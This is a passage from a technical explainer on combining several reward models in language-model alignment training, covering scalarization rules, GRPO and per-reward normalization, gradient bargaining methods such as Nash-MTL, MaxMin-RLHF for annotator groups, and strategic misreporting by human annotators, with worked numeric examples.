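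The method can also return a policy that is only weakly efficient, meaning that another policy may improve one score without lowering the rest. In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, two actions score (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). With weights of 0.99 and 0.01 and $\iota = 0.01$, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.0099 for both, so the method ranks them equally. Any weighted sum with positive weights ranks the second action higher. Qiu and colleagues recommend replacing the maximum with a smooth approximation, which better separates such cases.

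In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) found much weaker coverage in practice. In their first environment, a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. This environment has ten Pareto optimal solutions on a frontier that curves inward. They used Q-learning, which estimates the future rewards of each action, to train a policy for each of 11 evenly spaced weight settings, and averaged the results over ten runs. The weighted sum found two solutions and Chebyshev weights found three. Pareto Q-learning, which learns many policies at once without weights, found nine.

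The weighted sum found two solutions, both extremes, as the theory predicts. Qiu and colleagues' theorem assumes exact optimization and every possible weight, but Shah and Jeewa tried only 11 settings, and their algorithm applied the Chebyshev formula to estimated rewards at each step. Their poor result for Chebyshev weights therefore doesn't contradict the theorem. Hayes and colleagues explain that a non-linear utility of total rewards does not split into separate parts for past and future rewards, so methods that rely on that split can fail.

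The missing solutions also matter less if results are judged by their average. The weighted sum's two solutions scored (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64), where the first number is treasure and the second is time, expressed as a negative score. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an average of (9.81, −4.82), which is better on both objectives than (6.78, −7.46), the one solution that Pareto Q-learning missed. Someone planning a single voyage might still want that solution, because it guarantees a moderate treasure.

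In the second environment, where an agent moves through four rooms collecting three kinds of objects, the weighted sum did better. Shah and Jeewa's results table lists 12 solutions for the weighted sum and 9 for Chebyshev weights, although their text gives 14 and 11. Each method used 64 weight settings, so many settings led to the same solution or to none. The true frontier is unknown, and Pareto Q-learning could not provide a comparison because the environment has too many state-action pairs for it to store.

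## How each rule becomes a training signal

Training changes a network's parameters $\theta$ a little at a time, so a developer has to turn a rule for choosing among finished policies into a direction for the next step. For rules that combine averages, the chain rule of calculus gives that direction. If $W$ is the quantity a rule maximizes and $u_k$ is the average score on reward model $k$, then

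$$\nabla_\theta W(u) = \sum_k w_k \nabla_\theta u_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\partial W}{\partial u_k}$$

At each training step, every rule therefore acts like a weighted sum whose weights depend on the current averages. The developer estimates the averages, computes the weights, gives each response the single reward $\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)$ and trains as usual. A rule applied to single responses doesn't need these weights because its output for each response is already the reward.

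### The weights for each rule

In the two-reward example, with helpfulness listed first, the model starts at (10, 2) and the ideal point is (30, 8). If training has reached (16, 5), the gains are 6 and 3, which are 30% and 50% of the possible gains.

| Rule | Weight on reward $k$ | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | fixed | 1 | 1 |
| Maximin | 1 for the lowest gain, 0 for the rest | 0 | 1 |
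| Logarithm of the Nash product | $1/(u_k - d_k)$ | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | $1/(b_k - d_k)$ for the lowest fraction, 0 for the rest | 0.05 | 0 |

Starting from the same policy, maximin trains only harmlessness, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule trains only helpfulness, and the Nash product trains both. Garrido-Merchán observes that designers usually leave the disagreement point implicit, but of the rules here, only the weighted sum can be used without specifying it.

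The overall size of the weights matters when the developer also subtracts a KL penalty. With gains of 1 and 0.5, the Nash weights would be 1 and 2, six times as large as at (16, 5). A fixed penalty therefore restrains the model least at the start of training and more as the gains grow.

Maximin and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule have a different problem, which is that their weights jump. If the gains are 4.1 and 4, maximin puts all its weight on the second reward, and a small improvement there moves all the weight to the first. A smooth minimum avoids this:

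$$-\frac{1}{\mu}\log \sum_k e^{-\mu g_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-\mu g_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\mu g_j}}$$

Here $g_k$ is the gain $u_k - d_k$, or the fraction of the possible gain for the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. With $\mu = 1$, gains of 4.1 and 4 get weights of 0.475 and 0.525, while gains of 6 and 3 get 0.05 and 0.95. Lowering $\mu$ to 0.1 changes the second pair of weights to 0.43 and 0.57, which is close to an equally weighted sum. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* reports only the smooth form of Tchebycheff scalarization because it was more stable and performed better than the original.

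### When a gain is zero or negative

The Nash weight grows without limit as a gain approaches zero. If the starting model is the disagreement point, this happens at the first step, when every gain is zero. Below the disagreement point, the logarithm is undefined, but the formula $1/(u_k - d_k)$ still gives a weight, which is negative. A gain of −0.1 gives a weight of −10, which would train the model to score even lower. Maximizing the product without the logarithm is no safer, because two negative gains have a positive product, as when −3 and −5 multiply to +15.

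The table shows the weight on one reward under three repairs.

| Gain $g$ | No repair, $1/g$ | Floor, $1/\max(g,\,0.1)$ | Shifted logarithm, $1/(g+1)$ | Softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.91 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 0.99 | 3.5 |
| 0 | undefined | 10 | 1 | 3.6 |
| −0.1 | −10 | 10 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| −1 | −1 | 10 | undefined | 2.9 |
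| −2 | −0.5 | 10 | −1 | 0.04 |

A floor on the gain caps the weight, and clipping the weight at 10 does the same for positive gains. Developers have to apply the floor when computing the weight, as in the table. If they instead write the objective as $\log \max(g, 0.1)$ and use automatic differentiation, the derivative is zero below the floor, so the reward that has gained least gets no weight.

Using a shifted logarithm, $\log(g + c)$, has the same effect as lowering every disagreement score by $c$, so it can change which policy the rule selects. In the two-reward example, the selection stays at (25, 5) for any shift up to 15. A shift of 20 moves it to (26.7, 4), and by a shift of 30 it reaches (30, 2), which maximizes the equally weighted sum.

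The softplus column follows *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, which replaces each gain inside the logarithm with

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\big(1 + e^{\kappa g}\big)$$

The experiments use $\kappa = 5$, and the table assumes $\varepsilon = 0.001$. For large gains, the weight is almost the same as the plain Nash weight. Slightly below the disagreement point, it stays positive and moderate. Two points below, it nearly vanishes because $\varepsilon$ is then much larger than the other term, so a reward that has fallen that far would need some other protection.

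This optimizer starts with a competitive phase, in which each block of the network's parameters is trained to lower a different loss. The point where this phase ends is the disagreement point, so the bargaining phase starts there with every gain at zero. This division is natural in the main test, where a small network with one part for each of three regions solves a physics equation, but a language model has no obvious block of parameters for helpfulness.

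Even when the gains are positive, a developer has to estimate the averages from samples, and the reciprocal of a noisy estimate is too high on average. Suppose the true gain is 0.5, but half the batches give an estimate of 0.3 and the other half 0.7. The average weight is then 2.38 instead of 2. Averaging the scores over several batches before taking the reciprocal reduces the error.

### GRPO and the reward with the largest spread

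Many developers train with GRPO, which rescales rewards before using them. For each prompt $x$, the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ writes a group of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each response then gets an *advantage*, its reward measured in standard deviations from the group's mean. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, write the method as

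$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big\{\rho_i A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big\} - \beta D_i\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a good response's probability above $1+\epsilon$ times its value at the start of a round, or to lower a bad response's probability below $1-\epsilon$ times its starting value. The term $D_i$ penalizes distance from a reference model. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero.

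Adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. Vojnovic and Yun show that in a group of two, only the order of the rewards matters, since the advantages are always +1 and −1. They also show that, in very large groups, the method maximizes the rise in each prompt's average reward divided by the standard deviation of its rewards. A prompt whose responses differ by a tenth of a point therefore counts as much as one whose responses differ by ten points, and weights derived from overall averages no longer give the exact gradient of the Nash product. Dropping the division by the standard deviation fixes both problems.

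The division also cancels any factor common to all the weights, so Nash weights of 0.167 and 0.333 have the same effect on the advantages as weights of 1 and 2. One method in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, depending on how much the latest policy extends the frontier found so far. Standard GRPO cancels this factor too. The paper's other method changes the ratio between the weights. It moves weight towards the rewards whose gradients contribute most to overall improvement, whereas the Nash product gives more weight to those that have gained least.

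GRPO normalizes only the total reward, so it does not correct for differences in spread between the individual rewards. In the invented group of responses below, a learned model scores helpfulness, and a program returns 1 for a harmless response and 0 for a harmful one.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total | GRPO advantage | Each reward normalized, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
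| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1.24 | −0.21 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | −0.69 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 1.24 | 0.21 |

GRPO makes both harmful responses more probable. The two rewards have equal weights, but the helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 4.1 and the harmlessness scores only 0.5, so helpfulness determines how the responses rank.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. For uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.1$, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

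A reward with a low but positive correlation with the combined score still improves, only more slowly. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference* proves that, to first order, a small training step raises a reward's average if the reward's covariance with the combined score is positive and lowers it if the covariance is negative. In the table, harmlessness has a covariance of −1.75 with the combined score, so its average should fall.

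### Normalizing each reward separately

The table's last column uses MO-GRPO, which Ichihara and colleagues propose as a remedy. It normalizes each reward within the group and adds the results:

$$A_i^{\text{MO}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}$$

In this group, both rewards now have positive covariance with the advantage, 0.12 for helpfulness and 0.015 for harmlessness. Training most strongly reinforces the more helpful of the two harmless responses. Multiplying either reward by ten would not change the advantages.

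*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) arrives at nearly the same method from a different problem. Suppose two responses each receive two rewards of 0 or 1. GRPO produces the same pair of advantages whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although in the second case one response earns both rewards. GDPO normalizes each reward separately before adding them, so the advantages are twice as large in the second case. It then normalizes the sum over the whole batch, which keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards.

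GDPO applies the developer's weights after the first normalization, so a reward's units don't change the effect of its weight. Liu and colleagues warn that weights may still have little effect if one reward is much easier to raise than another. They suggest making the easy reward conditional, for example by rewarding short answers only if they are correct.

Separate normalization gives a form of scale invariance, but it isn't a bargaining rule because it has no disagreement point and doesn't track how much each reward has gained. Its weight on a reward is effectively $1/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of scores among current responses, while the Nash weight is $1/(u_k - d_k)$. Both cancel the reward's units, but they can move in opposite directions. Suppose a correctness check passes half the responses before training and 99% afterwards. The Nash weight starts out unbounded and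 falls to about 2, while $1/\sigma_k$ rises from 2 to about 10.

In practice, GDPO and MO-GRPO calculate each reward's spread within a small group of responses. If responses pass a check 99% of the time on every prompt, 92% of groups of eight contain no failure, so the check has no effect on them. In a group with one failure, that response gets −2.65 from the check and the others get 0.38 each. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains AI caregivers for people with dementia, notes that this can give a rare safety violation a large influence. It also objects that GDPO counts safety as just one of the task's five rewards. Normalization also magnifies noise. If a learned reward model's scores within a group differ only by small errors, those errors become as influential as real differences in another reward.

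Correlation between rewards can also make their influence unequal. Ichihara and colleagues show that uncorrelated rewards each have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards. When two rewards are correlated, each one's covariance with the sum is proportional to $1 + \text{correlation}$, which is never negative. With three rewards, the covariance can be negative. Suppose harmlessness has a correlation of −0.6 with each of two helpfulness rewards, which have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The formula from Ichihara and colleagues then gives harmlessness a correlation of −0.16 with the advantage, so training would lower it. Adding a reward model similar to one already in use can therefore cause training to lower a different reward, even after normalization.

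### Bargaining over gradients

*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between methods that combine rewards, those that combine advantages and those that combine gradients. Adding weighted gradients is the same as adding weighted advantages, except for the effect of clipping. But computing the gradients separately lets a developer choose the weights by looking at how the rewards conflict in the network's parameters.

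In Nash-MTL, Navon and colleagues apply the Nash bargaining solution at every training step. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of reward $k$, the direction in which that reward rises fastest. Navon and colleagues use losses instead of rewards, which reverses the signs. The possible agreements are all steps $\Delta$ up to some fixed length. Compared with taking no step, reward $k$ gains approximately $g_k \cdot \Delta$, so the Nash solution maximizes $\sum_k \log(g_k \cdot \Delta)$.

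Lengthening a step that raises every reward raises them all further, so the best step has the maximum length. At that point the objective's own gradient must be parallel to $\Delta$, since otherwise turning the step slightly would improve it:

$$\sum_k \frac{1}{g_k \cdot \Delta}\, g_k \;\parallel\; \Delta$$

Ignoring the length of the step, this means $\Delta = \sum_k \alpha_k g_k$ with $\alpha_k = 1/(g_k \cdot \Delta)$. Let $G$ be the matrix of inner products, $G_{kj} = g_k \cdot g_j$. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

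$$\alpha_k\,(G\alpha)_k = 1 \quad \text{for every } k$$

If another reward's gradient points against $g_k$, it reduces $(G\alpha)_k$, so $\alpha_k$ has to rise to compensate. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) uses the Nash product with exponents $p_k$, which changes the right-hand side to $p_k$.

With two rewards, the solution is to scale both gradients to the same length and add them. With more than two, a developer has to solve the condition numerically. Navon and colleagues do this by solving a series of convex problems. *S2T-RLHF* solves the same kind of condition by repeatedly moving each weight part of the way towards $1/(G\alpha)_k$, although its parties are sentences that share one response's reward.

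The other rules have counterparts among the methods that Navon and colleagues compare. Adding the gradients corresponds to the weighted sum. MGDA takes the shortest weighted average of the gradients, which is the direction that maximizes the smallest gain. IMTL-G takes a step at the same angle to every gradient. The largest gain reward $k$ could get from a step is proportional to the length of $g_k$, so equal angles mean equal fractions of the possible gains, as in the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Navon and colleagues object that IMTL-G can be inefficient, a weakness the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule shares when there are three or more parties.

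Suppose reward 1's gradient has length 10, reward 2's has length 1, and the angle between them is 120°. A step of length 1 then has these effects:

| Rule applied to the gradients | Change in reward 1 | Change in reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | +9.96 | −0.42 |
| Maximin (MGDA) | +0.82 | +0.82 |
| Nash product (Nash-MTL) | +5 | +0.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky (IMTL-G) | +5 | +0.5 |

Fang and colleagues take a more cautious approach for two rewards. When the gradients conflict, their method removes the part of each that opposes the other and adds what remains. In this example, a step of length 1 would raise the rewards by 8.2 and 0.08. If one reward has priority, the method leaves its gradient intact and adjusts only the other. When the gradients agree, it only partly reduces the difference in their lengths.

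Fang and colleagues also clip each reward's objective separately, which can change the update. Suppose a response's probability has already risen by 30% this round, the clipping limit is 20%, and the response's advantages under two rewards are +1 and −0.5. If the advantages are added before clipping, the total is +0.5, and clipping removes its effect on the update. With separate clipping, only the effect of the +1 is removed, so the −0.5 still pushes the probability down.

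Gradient bargaining needs no fixed disagreement score, but its weights can still become very large. For two gradients of length 1, each weight is 1 when the gradients are at right angles and 10 when they point in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.99). *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference* keeps the weights between a small positive minimum and a fixed maximum when it runs Nash-MTL with GRPO.

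The fairness of Nash-MTL applies to each step, not to the final model. In the two-reward case, a reward whose gradient is ten times as long gains ten times as much from a step, and nothing later evens out the totals. Navon and colleagues prove only that, under certain conditions, training converges to some Pareto stationary point, which depends on where training starts. In the two-reward picture, a model already at (30, 2) would stay there, because no step improves both rewards. Maximizing the Nash product of gains over (10, 2) would instead move it to (25, 5), lowering helpfulness by 5 points.

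### What each method costs

All these methods need every reward model to score every response. They differ in how many full training runs and backward passes (the computations that produce a gradient) they need. The table leaves out the KL penalty and assumes $K$ rewards.

| Method | Full training runs | Backward passes per update |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1 for each set of weights | 1 |
| Maximin or Nash product of averages | 1 | 1 |
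| Kalai-Smorodinsky on averages | 1, plus $K$ to estimate the ideal point | 1 |
| MO-GRPO or GDPO | 1 for each set of weights | 1 |
| Nash-MTL | 1 | $K$ |

On a robot benchmark with ten tasks, Navon and colleagues measured 40.7 seconds per episode for Nash-MTL and 7.3 seconds for plain joint training. Recalculating the weights only every 100 steps cut Nash-MTL's time to 7.9 seconds and lowered its success rate from 91% to 87%.

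Separate gradients slow training proportionally less for language models, because generating responses also takes time. Fang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on eight H200 chips, using separate gradients for correctness, length and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. An average step took 789 seconds, including 211 for generating responses, 474 for updating the policy and only 2.4 for computing advantages. Even if a single combined gradient cut the policy update to a third, the whole step would be only about 40% shorter. Each stored gradient for a model of this size also takes up about 8 gigabytes of memory in 16-bit numbers.

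Finding the ideal point can take more compute than the extra gradients. Fang and colleagues' 100 steps took 175 GPU-hours, so two more runs of that length, one for each reward, would triple the total. The weighted sum takes little compute only if the developer already knows the right weights. Liu and colleagues tried four weights for their length reward, and each one required another training run.

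## Learning separate reward models from people who disagree

The methods described so far start with reward models that are already trained. When each reward model represents a group of people, the developer first has to estimate that group's scores from its members' comparisons, and any errors in those estimates carry over into the policy.

In the example by Zhong and colleagues, two groups of equal size rank the answers A, B and C in opposite orders. A single reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons cannot identify B as the compromise. Fitting one reward model per group recovers the scores below.

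| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Nash product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | ½ | ½ | 1 | ¼ | ½ |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Nash product and maximin now select the compromise, B. The equally weighted sum still gives a tie, so separate reward models help here only if the developer also changes the rule for combining them. A coin toss between A and C would give the same average scores as B, but Zhong and colleagues consider only policies that always give the same answer to a given prompt.

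### What anonymous comparisons leave out

An even split can mean that everyone is indifferent or that two camps disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous two-way choices reveal only the aggregate preference, not whether people persistently disagree or were forced to choose between options they consider tied. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that estimators that minimize an average loss, as most practical methods do, cannot recover the spread of preferences from such data. Two comparisons from the same person are enough to recover it. Suppose half the annotators prefer A to B 95% of the time and the other half do so 5% of the time. If each annotator judged the pair twice, the two answers would match 90.5% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone were indifferent.

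A developer who only wants the equally weighted sum needs less information. Aouad and colleagues propose fitting a single reward model with a loss that counts how often its ranking disagrees with the recorded choices. If individual scores are spread symmetrically around the population average, this recovers the ranking by average score without knowing who made each choice. In a simulation with AI stand-ins for users, whose preferences need not be symmetric, the method cut disagreement with the population's preferences from 12% to 8%. It would still fail in their earlier example, where a mildly pleased majority outvotes a strongly opposed minority. It also estimates only the average, while maximin and the Nash product need each group's scores.

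### Estimating many groups together

Zhong and colleagues assume that the developer knows which party made each comparison, where a party is a person or a stakeholder group. They write party $m$'s score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$R_m(x,y) = \alpha_m^\top U^\top \phi(x,y) + C_0$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of $d$ numbers that describe the prompt and response, such as the output of a language model's last layer. The matrix $U$ condenses them into $r$ qualities that all parties care about, and $\alpha_m$ holds party $m$'s weights on those qualities. In the paper's simulation, with 24 features, three shared qualities and 24 parties, fitting a separate model for each party requires estimating 576 numbers, while this model requires 144.

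The method fits all parties jointly with the Bradley-Terry formula. Around each party's estimate it then draws a confidence set, the range of parameters $\theta_m$ that are plausible given the comparisons. Finally, it picks the policy with the best worst case:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M} \; \Big(\prod_{m=1}^{M} V_m(\pi;\theta_m)\Big)^{1/M}$$

$V_m$ is the policy's average score for party $m$, and each $\theta_m$ ranges over that party's confidence set. Suppose a party's estimated score is 5 ± 3 for one response and 4 ± 0.5 for another. The worst cases are 2 and 3.5, so the second response is the safer choice. This pessimism helps avoid choosing responses that score highly only because the data contain few comparisons like them.

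With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy's Nash welfare (the geometric mean of the parties' true average scores) falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons per party, or the smallest such number if parties differ. Quadrupling $n$ halves the bound. Adding parties shrinks the second term, because they help to estimate the shared qualities, but slowly raises the third, because more estimates could go wrong. The factor $C^*$ measures coverage, or how well each party's comparisons cover the kind of response that the best policy would give. It takes the value for the worst-covered party, so one group that never judged such responses can spoil the guarantee for the whole policy.

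Fitting each party separately would replace the expression in parentheses with roughly $d$. Ignoring constants, sharing therefore improves the bound only when there are more than about $r^2 \log d$ parties. With 4,096 features and five shared qualities, that is 208 parties, so the bound shows no benefit from sharing for a developer with three stakeholder groups. But it may understate the benefit. In the simulation, $r^2\log d$ is 29 and there were only 24 parties, yet joint fitting beat separate fitting at every sample size. Zhong and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to $C^*\sqrt{r/n}$, which leaves a gap of at least a factor of $\sqrt{r}$ between their guarantee and what might be possible.

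The same bound holds for the equally weighted sum and for maximin. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the choice of rule mainly determines what counts as a good outcome and has little effect on how hard the rewards are to learn. For the Nash product, that conclusion depends on the constant $C_0$, which they set high enough to keep every score well above zero. The geometric mean $W$ changes at the rate $W/(M V_m)$ as party $m$'s value changes. If two parties both have a value of 4, an error of 0.01 in one value changes $W$ by 0.005. If the values are 4 and 0.04, the same error in the smaller one changes $W$ by about 0.05.

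Adding a large constant prevents this problem but, like the shifted logarithm, makes the Nash product behave more like a sum. If we add 10 to every score in the example with A, B and C, B still wins, but only by 110.25 to 110. If a developer measures gains from the starting model, those gains are near zero early in training, and the equal-rate result doesn't cover that case.

The simulation had three prompts, nine possible responses to each, and three clusters of eight parties with different preferences. Half the parties in each cluster supplied twice as many comparisons as the others. Zhong and colleagues fitted a single pooled reward model in two ways, weighting either all comparisons equally or all parties equally. Both fell well short of the best policy however much data they received, so correcting for unequal sample sizes doesn't fix the problem with pooling. The test was a small synthetic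 problem that didn't involve a language model.

Zhong and colleagues also cover parties whose preferences are cyclic and so cannot be represented by scores. They average the parties' preference margins for each pair of responses and look for the mixture of responses that does best against its strongest competitor. But averaging discards information that separate reward models preserved. In the example with A, B and C, every average margin is zero, so this method cannot identify B either.

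### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) brought maximin into language model training from human feedback. It starts with a single reward model trained on mixed data, which learns the groups' average preference, weighted by how many comparisons each group supplies. Suppose 20% of annotators prefer the shorter of two responses 90% of the time, and the rest prefer it 30% of the time. The pooled figure is 42%, so the fitted model gives the longer response a higher score. This is 48 percentage points from the minority's preference but only 12 from the majority's.

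Their general result is a lower bound on the mismatch between the pooled reward model's parameters $\theta^*$ and those of group $u$, $\theta_u^*$:

$$\lVert \theta^* - \theta_u^* \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data and $D$ caps the size of the features. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their preference distributions. The factor $1-\eta_u$ is 0.8 for a group that supplies 20% of the data and 0.2 for one that supplies 80%.

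From this, Chakraborty and colleagues derive what they call an impossibility result. A policy trained on the pooled reward must do worse for group $u$ than the policy that suits that group best, and the minimum loss grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. But no single policy, including a maximin policy, can match two groups' different ideals. The theorem is a reason to fit separate reward models, but not a reason to prefer maximin to another rule for combining them.

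Chakraborty and colleagues find the groups with expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes that annotator's recorded choices most probable, then refits each reward model on the annotators assigned to it. If one model gives each of an annotator's ten choices a probability of 0.6 and the other gives each 0.5, the ten choices together are about six times more probable under the first. The developer must know which comparisons came from the same person and choose how many groups to look for, but doesn't need to know anyone's group in advance.

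The developer then repeatedly estimates each group's average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise the reward of the group with the lowest average, minus a KL penalty. The update uses PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm related to GRPO.

The first experiment trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. The majority group, which supplied 80% of the preference data, wanted positive reviews, and the minority group wanted short ones. Training on a single pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while the maximin policy's reviews were positive and fairly short.

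The larger experiments used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators who had opposing preferences. Expectation-maximization assigned every annotator to the correct group after four rounds. A single reward model became much less accurate for the minority as the groups became more unequal. With equal groups, it predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. At a ratio of ten to one, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

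The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained models' answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B. Group B is the minority in the ten-to-one data.

| Training | Pair 1: A / B | Pair 2: A / B | Pair 3: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
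| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Maximin has the highest win rates in the table for both groups, but comparing it with the last row is not entirely fair. Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the two reward models from equal numbers of users in each group, so the last row differs from maximin in its data as well as its rule. Maximin gains 2 to 8 points for group B and 1 to 2 points for group A over the single reward with equal groups. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The minority's poor results in the last row are more convincing because they recur in all three pairs.

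### When the minority is small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with different minority shares. They found that MaxMin-RLHF needs a minority share of about 20% to bring the two groups to rough parity. Maximin can give the minority's reward model all the weight in training, but this doesn't help much if the developer fitted that model to very few comparisons.

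Their remedy resembles Zhong and colleagues' use of shared qualities. All groups' reward models share a layer trained on everyone's comparisons, and each group has its own weights on top of that layer. They tested it on two tasks in which the groups partly agree. In the first, the majority wants short film reviews and the minority wants reviews that are positive and, to a lesser extent, short. In the second, both groups want correct answers to school mathematics problems, but the majority prefers brief answers and the minority detailed, step-by-step ones. The table gives the minority's average score.

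| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews: shared layer | Mathematics: MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics: shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Maximin training with the true rewards instead of estimated ones scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, so estimation error still hurt performance even at a 20% share. On mathematics, the shared layer helped only up to a 10% share. Above that, separate reward models did better, presumably because the minority then had enough data of its own and the shared layer was a constraint.

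Mukherjee and colleagues also derive how many comparisons are enough for maximin. Their formula includes extra comparisons for identifying the worst-off group, and the number of these rises roughly sixteenfold when the measured difference between groups halves. This seems to contradict Zhong and colleagues' finding that maximin is no harder than the sum. However, both results are upper limits, and the extra comparisons may be unnecessary. If two groups' average scores are almost tied, it is hard to tell which is lower, but a mistake makes little difference to the minimum.

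Their formula measures the difference between groups by entropy, meaning how widely each group's ideal policy spreads its probability over responses. They argue that the group with the highest entropy is the worst off. That can be true only if each group's scores have a fixed zero point, because subtracting 10 from all of a group's scores can make it the worst-off group without changing its ideal policy.

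MaxMin-RLHF has the same difficulty, since comparisons don't determine the zero point and maximin has to compare levels. Wang and colleagues point out that if one reward model gives every response a lower score than another does, maximin may ignore the other entirely. They therefore shift each reward, prompt by prompt:

$$\tilde r_k(x,y) = r_k(x,y) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_k(x,y')/\beta}\big]$$

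After this shift, the average reward minus the KL penalty equals $-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi_k]$, where $\pi_k$ is the best policy for reward $k$ alone. Maximin then selects the policy that minimizes the largest divergence from any of these single-reward policies. The shift removes the arbitrary zero point, but a reward with a larger scale still produces a more extreme $\pi_k$.

Wang and colleagues also tested MaxMin-RLHF on Qwen 2.5-7B with rewards for being helpful, harmless and humorous, each rescaled by its mean and standard deviation. Its lowest win rate against the starting model was 44.6% with a weak KL penalty and 46.1% with a strong one, both for helpfulness. Combining three separately trained models with equal weights gave lowest win rates of 44.8% with the weak penalty and 50.0% with the strong one. Maximizing the lowest estimated reward, which is meant to help the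 worst-off objective, therefore didn't produce the best result for that objective.

### When people misreport their preferences

All these methods assume that people answer honestly. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider annotators who know the rule and want to influence the policy. A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. They prove that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor Zhong and colleagues' method with the weighted sum is strategyproof.

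Their examples describe each response by two features and each annotator by a weight on each feature. In a small variation on these examples, an annotator can manipulate all four rules with the same false report. Response a has features (0.5, 0.5) and response b has (0.75, 0.2). Annotator 1 cares only about the first feature and annotator 2 only about the second, so their true scores are 0.5 and 0.5 for a, and 0.75 and 0.2 for b. Annotator 1 then pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, which changes their reported scores to 0 for a and 0.55 for b. The developer must choose one response, and gains are measured from a score of zero.

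| Rule | Honest: a | Honest: b | After the lie: a | After the lie: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | **1.00** | 0.95 | 0.50 | **0.75** |
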